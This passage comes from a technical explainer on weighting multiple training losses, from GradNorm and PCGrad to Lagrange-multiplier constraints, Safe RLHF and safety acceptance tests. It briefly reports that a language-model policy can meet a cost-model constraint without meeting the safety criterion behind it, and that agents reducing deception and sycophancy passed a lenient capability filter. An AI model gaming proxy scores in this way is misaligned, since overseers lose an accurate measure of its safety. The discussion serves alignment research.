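Here G_i is the size of term i's weighted gradient, Ḡ is the average of these sizes and α sets the strength of the correction. After each training step, the procedure adjusts the weights to bring the gradients closer to their targets, then rescales the weights to keep their sum the same. It measures gradients only in the last layer that all the tasks share. In one of the experiments, this added about 5% to training time.

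Suppose the common loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 while the rare loss is still at its initial value of 2.0. The ratios are 0.2 and 1, so r_i is 1/3 for the common term and 5/3 for the rare one. With α = 1, GradNorm's target is for the rare term's gradient to be five times as large as the common term's. With α = 1.5 the factor is about 11, and with α = 0 the target is equal gradients. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out that GradNorm is designed to balance the pace of learning and does not account for a task's noise.

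GradNorm has the same weakness as group DRO when a term can't improve. In the face experiments, the classifiers for glasses and pose always settled on the most common answer and stopped learning. Chen and colleagues warn that it tends to keep raising the weights of such terms, which holds back tasks that could still improve.

The researchers also compared GradNorm with 100 networks that had random fixed weights, using photographs of rooms and three tasks. None of the 100 did as well, although all the networks trained for less than a fifth of the usual time. GradNorm had lowered the depth weight to below 0.1, with the three weights adding up to 3. If the researchers drew each weight uniformly between zero and one before rescaling, only about three of the 100 networks would have had such a low depth weight. A search concentrated on low depth weights might have done much better.

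A second experiment is more informative. The researchers averaged GradNorm's weights over a run and trained a new network with those averages as fixed weights:

| Error (lower is better) | Equal weights | GradNorm | GradNorm's average weights, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network: depth | 0.658 | 0.629 | 0.638 |
| Larger network: room corners | 8.39 | 7.73 | 7.69 |
| Larger network: surface direction | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
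| Smaller network: depth | 0.697 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Smaller network: room corners | 7.80 | 7.32 | 7.63 |
| Smaller network: surface direction | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.156 |

On the larger network, the fixed weights did about as well as GradNorm, so most of the benefit came from finding good values. On the smaller one, changing the weights during training further improved results on depth and room corners.

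### Gradient surgery

Yet another approach edits the gradients themselves. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step for one term makes the other worse. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

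It does the same for g₂, using the original g₁, and leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged.

Take g₁ = (4, 0) for the common cases and g₂ = (−1, 1) for the rare ones. Their dot product is −4, so they conflict:

g₁′ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂′ = (−1, 1) + ¼ × (4, 0) = (0, 1)

| | Direction | Change in common loss | Change in rare loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η | −10η |
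| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −8η | +η × (−1) | −9η |

Following the plain sum harms the rare cases, while following the edited sum helps both terms but makes slightly slower progress on the total. With two terms, a small PCGrad step never makes either one worse, because each edited gradient is at right angles to the other term's original gradient.

The edited sum is also a weighted sum. The direction (2, 3) equals 1.25 × (4, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1), so a developer who used weights of 1.25 and 3 for this step would get the same result. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that such weights always exist, so PCGrad amounts to changing the weights at every step.

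If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both completely and training stops. In the earlier example with one parameter, (a/2)(θ − 1)² + (b/2)(θ + 1)², the two slopes have opposite signs everywhere between −1 and 1. Training that starts at θ = 0 therefore never moves, and training that starts at θ = 3 with small steps stops near 1. The starting point determines the trade-off, whatever weights a and b the developer chooses. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses, PCGrad ends either at such a point or at the minimum of the sum. They argue that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

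With more than two terms, the result depends on the order of the edits, so PCGrad picks the order at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this randomness is important for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right. It also criticizes the method for lacking a clear objective at each step.

Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to a combination of conflicting gradients, gradients of very unequal size, and high curvature, where the slopes change quickly along the step. They don't consider conflict harmful by itself, since a step along the plain sum of the gradients can still lower the total loss. They prove that when all three conditions hold and the learning rate is large enough, a PCGrad step leaves a lower total than the plain step. But the rate they require is above 2/ℓ, where ℓ is the minimum curvature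 along the plain step. At that rate the plain step doesn't lower the total, a problem that a smaller learning rate could also fix. The proof gives sufficient conditions, so PCGrad may also help in other cases.

PCGrad's strongest results came from tasks with simulated robot arms. It learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training learned less than half of each set. Training a separate model for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger.

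### Comparisons with well-tuned plain sums

Kurin and colleagues suspected that the plain sum of the losses had done worse in earlier comparisons because researchers hadn't set it up well. They tested it, with every weight at 1, against PCGrad and several other methods that edit or reweight gradients. They gave every method, including the plain sum, standard protection against overfitting, such as dropout, L2 penalties and early stopping. On overlapping handwritten digits, celebrity faces with 40 attributes and street scenes, no method consistently beat the plain sum.

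The same was true of the robot tasks once the researchers had stabilized training, partly by putting the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. They believe the earlier plain baseline did badly because it lacked this step. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher than the plain sum's. A plain run took about 15 hours, and a PCGrad run took more than a week. On the celebrity faces, PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower because it computes a separate gradient for each of the 40 attributes.

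They propose that the specialized methods work partly by preventing overfitting. PCGrad can reduce overfitting because it can stop before it reaches a minimum of the sum and because its random order adds noise. Without dropout or penalties, the specialized methods began to overfit later than the plain sum on the celebrity faces. GradNorm's results on the room photographs also fit this explanation, since its training loss for depth was higher than with equal weights but its test error was lower.

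Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights of the plain sum instead of leaving them equal. They trained each model to translate English into two languages. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates, and drew a Pareto front from the best results. They then trained models with GradNorm, PCGrad and three other methods, tuning the learning rate for those too.

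For French with Chinese and French with German, every adaptive method ended up on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights, and in most runs its weights hardly changed during training. For French with Romanian, French had 41 million examples and Romanian had 610,000. A fixed mixture of about 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages, while the adaptive methods stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse. They also did worse than well-chosen fixed weights on street scenes.

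The two studies reached different conclusions about equal weights. Kurin and colleagues found them good enough with proper regularization. In the street scenes studied by Xin and colleagues, the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the models on the Pareto front were trained with a segmentation weight below 0.2 out of 1. Royer and colleagues, who started from the earlier findings, also found that equal weights were rarely the best, even when the training loss was the same as the metric and equal weights therefore seemed the obvious choice.

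Royer and colleagues also measured how often gradients conflict. Conflicts were common, but their frequency depended little on the loss weights or the model's size. If good and bad weights produce about the same number of conflicts, counting conflicts isn't a reliable way to judge the weights.

Published results for the same method vary so much that small gains mean little. Across the studies that Xin and colleagues collected, the plain sum's error on celebrity faces ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, and PCGrad's covered almost the same range. In their own tests, the plain sum had an error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%. In translation, the best result varied six to seven times as much across only three learning rates as it did across random seeds, so repeating runs with different seeds wouldn't be enough to reveal a badly tuned baseline. Kurin and colleagues say that some papers, including Yu and colleagues',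 also reported results on the same validation data that they could use to choose a model.

### The case for the adaptive methods

The critics' own caveats leave open the possibility that these methods are useful. Xin and colleagues call the grid search behind their fronts computationally prohibitive, so a method that finds a good point in one run would still be useful. They tested only supervised learning. Kurin and colleagues accept that equal weights may fail in some settings, and that some of the methods might have gained from more tuning than was feasible. They also did not test GradNorm or uncertainty weighting.

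Yu and colleagues conclude from their robot experiments that changing the direction of the gradients matters. Keeping only PCGrad's changes to the gradients' size worked much worse than the full method, and about as well as GradNorm. But different weights also change the direction of the sum, as the example with weights of 1.25 and 3 shows, so this result doesn't rule out a plain sum with better weights.

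A fair test of the practical claim has to include the compute used to search for weights. For two terms, nine runs with a small model may take less compute than one run with a large model and 40 separate gradients. For a dozen terms, no developer can search a full grid, so a method that needs only one run has a clear advantage, even if the best fixed weights would match it.

### Learning pretraining weights from a later task

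Pretraining on event sequences, such as bank transactions or hospital records, can easily involve a dozen loss terms, because each event has several fields and predicting each field has its own loss. In *When Losses Align*, Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026) present GraP, a method that chooses the weights based on which terms help with a later labeled task, such as predicting whether a customer will leave.

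If a training step follows the weighted sum of the gradients g_k, a small increase in the weight w_k changes the later task's loss by

−η g_later · g_k

per unit of weight, where g_later is the gradient of the later task. The method therefore raises the weights of terms whose gradients point the same way as the later task's and lowers the weights of those that point the other way. It also keeps the length of the combined gradient fixed, so that the weights can't act as a hidden learning rate. To save time, it compares gradients at the network's shared output instead of following each one back through the whole network.

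Suppose the gradients are those from the PCGrad example and the later task consists only of rare cases, so that g_later is (−1, 1). Its dot product is −4 with the common term's gradient and 2 with the rare term's, so the method lowers the common term's weight and raises the rare term's. If the developer wants the model to learn both kinds of case, the later task has to include both, in proportions the developer chooses. The developer therefore chooses one target instead of many weights. The labeled data also influence training, so the developer needs fresh data for the final metrics.

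The table shows average scores over five datasets for three types of network:

| | Equal weights | PCGrad | GradNorm | GraP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 77.51 | 77.57 | 77.76 | 77.94 |
| Transformer | 75.39 | 74.85 | 76.14 | 77.08 |
| HT-Transformer | 74.28 | 74.21 | 76.11 | 77.81 |

GraP and GradNorm both beat equal weights on all three, while PCGrad made almost no difference or did slightly worse. These results favor the adaptive methods over an untuned plain sum, but the advantage mostly disappears when the sum is tuned. In a version of the task with one fewer term, GraP averaged 77.36, 77.40 and 78.16, compared with 77.43, 77.07 and 77.97 for weights found by an automated search.

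The difference in training time is much larger. GraP lengthened each pass through the data by about a third, while the researchers estimate that an automated search takes around 50 full training runs. However, GraP needed more memory, up to 3.7 times as much on one dataset. It still worked with only 5% of the labels on the two datasets where they tested this.

On images, the choice of weights hardly mattered. GradNorm had the highest average, but most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. GraP gave one term a weight near zero, and removing that term left performance about the same, so researchers can also use GraP to find terms that aren't needed. Because changing the weights early in training could hurt the final result, Karpukhin and Savchenko also trained a new model with the weights fixed at GraP's medians, much as the GradNorm researchers had done with their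 average weights.

### What saves search and what moves the front

Apart from grid search, all of these methods are useful mainly because they reduce the search for good weights. At each step they follow a weighted sum of the original gradients, and if the weights settle, training stops where that sum is zero. A sum of the losses with those weights fixed also has zero gradient there. This holds even where PCGrad stops early. For example, if the opposing gradients have sizes 4 and 1, weights of 1 and 4 make them cancel. Training with those fixed weights might still end somewhere else, because the losses of deep networks aren't convex, and the results for the smaller GradNorm network show that the path taken during training can affect where it ends. But the experiments give little evidence that adaptive weights regularly reach trade-offs that well-chosen fixed weights can't.

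Xin and colleagues improved both languages at once by using a larger model. Computing separate gradients for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With a plain sum of the losses, they could train a network four times as deep at a similar speed, and the deeper network was better at French and Chinese for every weighting. Kurin and colleagues found that better regularization similarly helped every method they tested on the celebrity faces.

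For a rare-case term, the choice among the methods that save a search over weights matters more than the averages suggest. Uncertainty weighting is risky because it lowers the weight of a term that is doing badly. GradNorm raises that weight, but it can waste training on cases that no model could get right. GraP follows the mix of cases the developer puts in the later task. With any of these methods, a developer can record the weights from one run, hold them fixed in a second, and vary them slightly in each direction. This takes a few runs and shows how much each criterion improves or worsens.

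## Replacing weights with constraints

A developer may be unable to say how many common mistakes are as bad as one rare mistake, and still know what level of performance on rare cases is acceptable. Constrained training starts from that level. It minimizes one loss while keeping another quantity within a stated limit:

minimize f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε

In the running example, f is the error on common cases and g is the error on rare ones. Requiring the model to be right on at least 85% of rare cases sets ε to 0.15. Model A fails this requirement because its error on rare cases is 0.80. Models B, C and D meet it, and B has the lowest error on common cases of the three, so minimizing f under this constraint selects B without any λ.

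Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should start from constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their case has three premises:

1. Some trade-offs are out of reach of every fixed weight.
2. A weight doesn't state the level it will produce, so finding a suitable one can take many training runs.
3. A weighted penalty turns a requirement into something that training can trade away.

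### A trade-off that no weight reaches

Their example for the first premise has one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, such as 0.6. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x is about 0.64, where sin x reaches the limit of 0.6 and cos x is 0.8.

Now replace the limit with a weight c and minimize cos x + c sin x:

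| x | cos x | sin x | Sum, c = 0.5 | Sum, c = 0.75 | Sum, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 1.57 | 0 | 1 | **0.5** | **0.75** | 1.5 |

Any weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, while any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At exactly 1, both values of x give the same sum. A weight of 0.75 matches the slope of the trade-off at the right answer and would select that answer on a bowl-shaped problem, but here it makes the sum highest at that answer instead of lowest.

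The cause is the shape of the Pareto front. Plotting sin x against cos x gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line outward from the origin until it touches the front, and on this front the line always touches an end first.

A fixed weight can still work if it applies only to the excess over the limit:

cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.6)

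For any c above 2, this sum is lowest at exactly the right x. The ordinary weighted sum fails because reducing sin x keeps lowering it after the limit is met. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism because these are an established way to solve constrained problems.

The example proves that such trade-offs exist, but not that they are common in neural networks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied this in linear networks with a hidden layer shared by several tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do as well as possible on all of them at once. The front is then a single point, and any choice of loss weights leads to it. The same is true for large networks that can fit every training example.

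With fewer units than tasks, the tasks compete, and the possible results form several intersecting surfaces. A weighted sum can't select solutions in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which can include balanced ones. Suppose three tasks share one unit, and the ideal predictions for any two of them have a correlation of −0.3. The unit can explain 35% of the variation in every task, or 87% in one task and 22% in each of the other two. There are three such lopsided solutions, one favoring each task. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of them has a weighted sum of 0.43 or more, compared with 0.35 for the balanced solution. So no weighted sum will select the balanced solution, although it is on the Pareto front.

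On a real dataset, Hu and colleagues also found that specialized optimizers reached balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. This seems to conflict with the studies in which tuned weighted sums matched such optimizers, but the networks in those studies may have had enough capacity to avoid the problem. Weighted sums can therefore miss some balanced solutions, which probably matters most when a small model has to handle many tasks.

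Hu and colleagues suggest another solution, choosing between models at random. In the cosine example, using x = 0 40% of the time and x = π/2 the other 60% gives an average sin x of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4, half the cos x of the best single model. But every use of x = π/2 breaks the limit, so this helps only if the limit applies to the average.

### How training adjusts a multiplier

The usual method for large networks turns the constraint into a term whose weight changes during training:

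L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ (g(θ) − ε)

Here λ is a multiplier. It normally starts at zero, and each round of training has three steps:

1. Measure how far g is above or below the limit.
2. Update the multiplier: λ_new = max(0, λ + η_λ (g − ε)), where η_λ is a step size.
3. Update the model as usual, with λ_new as the weight on g.

The multiplier rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model meets it with room to spare. With η_λ = 0, the method is ordinary training with a fixed weight.

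If training settles, the final multiplier measures how much tightening the limit worsens the other criterion. In the cosine example it is 0.75, so tightening the limit from 0.60 to 0.59 raises the lowest possible cos x by about 0.0075. A constraint still implies an exchange rate between the criteria, but the developer learns it from training instead of guessing it beforehand.

Training doesn't always settle on one model, though. Suppose A and B are the only models available, each round picks the one with the lower weighted sum, and η_λ is 0.1. With λ at zero, training picks A. A's rare error is 0.65 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.065, which is above the threshold of 0.029, and training switches to B. B's rare error is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.005 per round, and after eight rounds it is low enough for training to pick A again. From then on, training picks A once every 14 rounds.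 The average rare error over a full cycle is exactly 0.15, which meets the limit, but a developer who stops in a round that picks A gets a model that exceeds it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why this happens even in smooth problems. In its simplest case, training adjusts x to raise the product xy and y to lower it, and the solution is at x = y = 0. If both are updated at once with step size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outward. The standard guarantees cover only the average over all the steps, but developers deploy the last model. Li and colleagues base each update on a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last model then converges to the solution if training can set the probability of every response freely, and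 to somewhere near it for an actual network.

Ramirez and colleagues instead make the multiplier respond to changes in the violation as well as to the violation itself. λ jumps as soon as the violation grows, and drops before the model overshoots when the violation shrinks. In the cosine example, plain updates oscillated or got stuck at one end, but training with strong damping of this kind found the right x at every limit they tested. However, the damping strength also has to be tuned.

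### Seven runs to find one weight

For the second premise, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits while removing at least half of its connections. They searched for a penalty weight that would leave 50% of the connections, give or take one percentage point:

| Run | Weight | Connections left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
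| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They cite earlier work in which a multiplier reached such a target in one run. In their own timing test, the constrained version took only 1.6% longer per run.

The search was slow, but developers would have little reason to complete it for this task. All seven networks, including the one with the fewest connections, classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly. A developer who only needed to stay below 50% could have stopped after the second run.

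The other experiment provides stronger evidence. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points, split evenly between two classes, while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalty weights, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. None came within one percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% and an accuracy of 74%. The researchers then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen of them reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

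In those 15 runs, the multiplier ended between 1.83 and 1.86, in the gap between 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight there. The sweep therefore shows that the useful range of weights can be narrow, while a multiplier works with a wide range of step sizes.

### Whether a penalty weakens a requirement

The third premise is that constraints make developers easier to hold accountable. If a developer lowers the required accuracy on rare cases from 85% to 80%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a weight from 0.05 to 0.03 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce unsafe responses but ends up producing a few for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that isn't explicit in its weighted objective.

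This is a good reason to write the level down, but not necessarily to change the training method. A team can make the requirement just as visible by training with any weights and refusing to release a model that misses the stated level. Constrained training also steers the model toward the level, so fewer finished models should fail the check.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied multipliers to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers then used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmful responses above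 zero.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize average reward subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The number d controls how strict the limit is. But an average can hide severe failures. If 98 responses have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 40, the average is −0.18, which meets a limit of zero.

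Training updates the multiplier from a running average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, uses the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ × (average cost relative to the limit)

where α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. The method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier shifts the balance between the terms without making the training steps much larger.

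Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's evaluation prompts. Each round also added new human judgments, and later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the drop can't all be attributed to the constraint. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers didn't train a model with the weight fixed near the multiplier's typical value, so the advantage may come from finding a good weight rather than from changing it during training.

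### Later versions

Several later methods try to fix weaknesses in Safe RLHF. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize its cost model, which learns from both safety labels and comparisons. Five responses to one prompt give only five labels but ten comparisons. The comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range, because another response was safer. The model also reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the text mentioned lock picking. A policy can therefore satisfy a constraint on this score exactly without meeting the safety criterion the score is meant to measure.

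They train a new cost model on safety labels alone and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess, like the one that works in the cosine example. If the average rewards of any two models differ by at most R, the best model under a penalty weight of λ exceeds the limit by no more than R/λ, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any gain in reward. This assumes that training finds the best model, which nobody can ensure for a large network.

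Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address the problem with averages in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method, RAD, compares the model's whole range of costs, from the mildest responses to the worst, with that of a reference model. They report fewer harmful responses than with Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, at similar helpfulness.

However, the constraint as written adds up the improvements at each point in the range and ignores any deterioration. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −1 in 99% of cases and 50 in the rest. The measured improvement is 0.99, even though the worst responses have become much worse. A developer can mostly fix this with another version of the method that puts extra weight on the worst responses, but must then choose weights again, this time for different degrees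 of harm.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model writes its response, rather than during training, and leaves the model unchanged.

None of these methods guarantees that a model won't learn an easy criterion at the expense of a hard one. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways to combine rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on math problems, including a multiplier method. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method, including the multiplier method, while the other two criteria improved. On a newer model of similar size, the multiplier method and most of the others improved all three criteria, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

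They explain the decline with a formula for one small training step of size η:

change in reward m ≈ η × covariance(reward m, combined score)

A reward improves if the responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.05 with conciseness. With equal weights, the covariance between accuracy and the sum is −0.01, so accuracy falls. Accuracy would rise if its weight were above 1.25. If its variance later drops to 0.02 and the covariance with conciseness stays the same, the weight has to exceed 2.5. A multiplier can adjust the weight in this way, but it rises only after a criterion has missed its stated level, so it does not prevent declines that stay above that level.

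### Checking the level on new data

Meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it in use. Once a network has memorized the rare training examples, the multiplier falls to zero and the rare cases stop influencing training, even if the model does badly on new patients. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection but reply that penalties have the same weakness. A developer can instead update the multiplier using held-out rare cases, but then needs a separate set to compute the final metric.

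Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate safety test. They accept a model only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the desired confidence. If the model fails, the procedure returns "no solution found". Training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, so that the finished model is likely to pass.

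In 30 trials at 90% confidence, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger dataset. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and the method guarantees no lower rate. Because every model passed, the trials don't show how well the test rejects models that exceed the limit. The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model on prompts that resemble the test prompts.

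In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The agents' score depended only on safety, but an automatic filter limited the loss of capability. It rejected any method that lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following so much that the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

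The best method for each of the ten problems reduced that problem, but all ten methods also lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The filter let these through because it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers say it rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. The filter is also more lenient than a standard significance test. With 200 prompts and an accuracy near 60%, the two confidence intervals stop overlapping only at a difference of about 14 points, while a standard test would detect a drop of about 10. Any method that passed the filter was eligible, so the search did not favor methods that preserved more capability.

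The safety test and the capability filter place the burden of proof on opposite sides. For the running example, the table shows what this means with 100 rare test cases, a required accuracy of 85% and a 5% significance level:

| Rule | Mistakes allowed | Model with 90% accuracy passes | Model with 80% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if the data show that accuracy is above 85% | 8 | 32% of the time | 0.1% of the time |
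| Reject only if the data show that accuracy is below 85% | 21 | almost always | 65% of the time |

Model B meets the requirement but would usually fail under the stricter rule. The test set would need about 280 rare cases for Model B to pass 80% of the time. For a dangerous disease, rejecting a good model may be better than accepting a bad one, but the developer should choose the rule deliberately.

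The same shortage of data affects training. A random batch of 100 contains one rare case on average, so the measured rare error is usually 0, 1 or missing. Running averages make the multiplier steadier but slower to react.

### Accuracy as a constraint

A limit on accuracy is hard to enforce with gradient descent because accuracy has no useful slope. Ramirez and colleagues avoided this problem in their classification experiment by limiting the average predicted probability instead. A developer could similarly limit the average loss on rare cases, but would have to guess which loss corresponds to 85% accuracy.

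Updating the multiplier requires only the value of g, not its slope. The developer can therefore use the actual error rate to adjust λ and a smooth loss to adjust the model. This keeps the limit in units that people understand. But the two updates then use different formulas, which weakens the theory behind the method. If the smooth loss falls without reducing the error rate, the multiplier keeps rising, and the constraint may outweigh the common cases in training.

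A multiplier can also keep rising because no available model meets the limit. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a useful warning sign. Group DRO has a similar problem with groups that can't improve, but with a constraint the developer can at least see which stated level can't be met.

### When there is no natural limit

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences, such as a preference for shorter answers, and for quantities without a clear threshold. A constraint of 4,000 tokens would accept an answer of 3,999 tokens and reject one of 4,001, even though their lengths are almost the same.

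Constrained training gives a model no credit for exceeding a limit, even a sensible one. Suppose model E is right on 97.1% of common cases and 85% of rare ones. It meets the 85% requirement and has a lower error rate on common cases than B, so constrained training selects it over B. Over 10,000 cases, E makes about 10 fewer common mistakes than B and five more rare ones. Anyone who considers a rare mistake three times as bad as a common one would rather have B. To express that preference, the developer can keep a weighted term for rare cases in the objective and use the constraint only to set the minimum.
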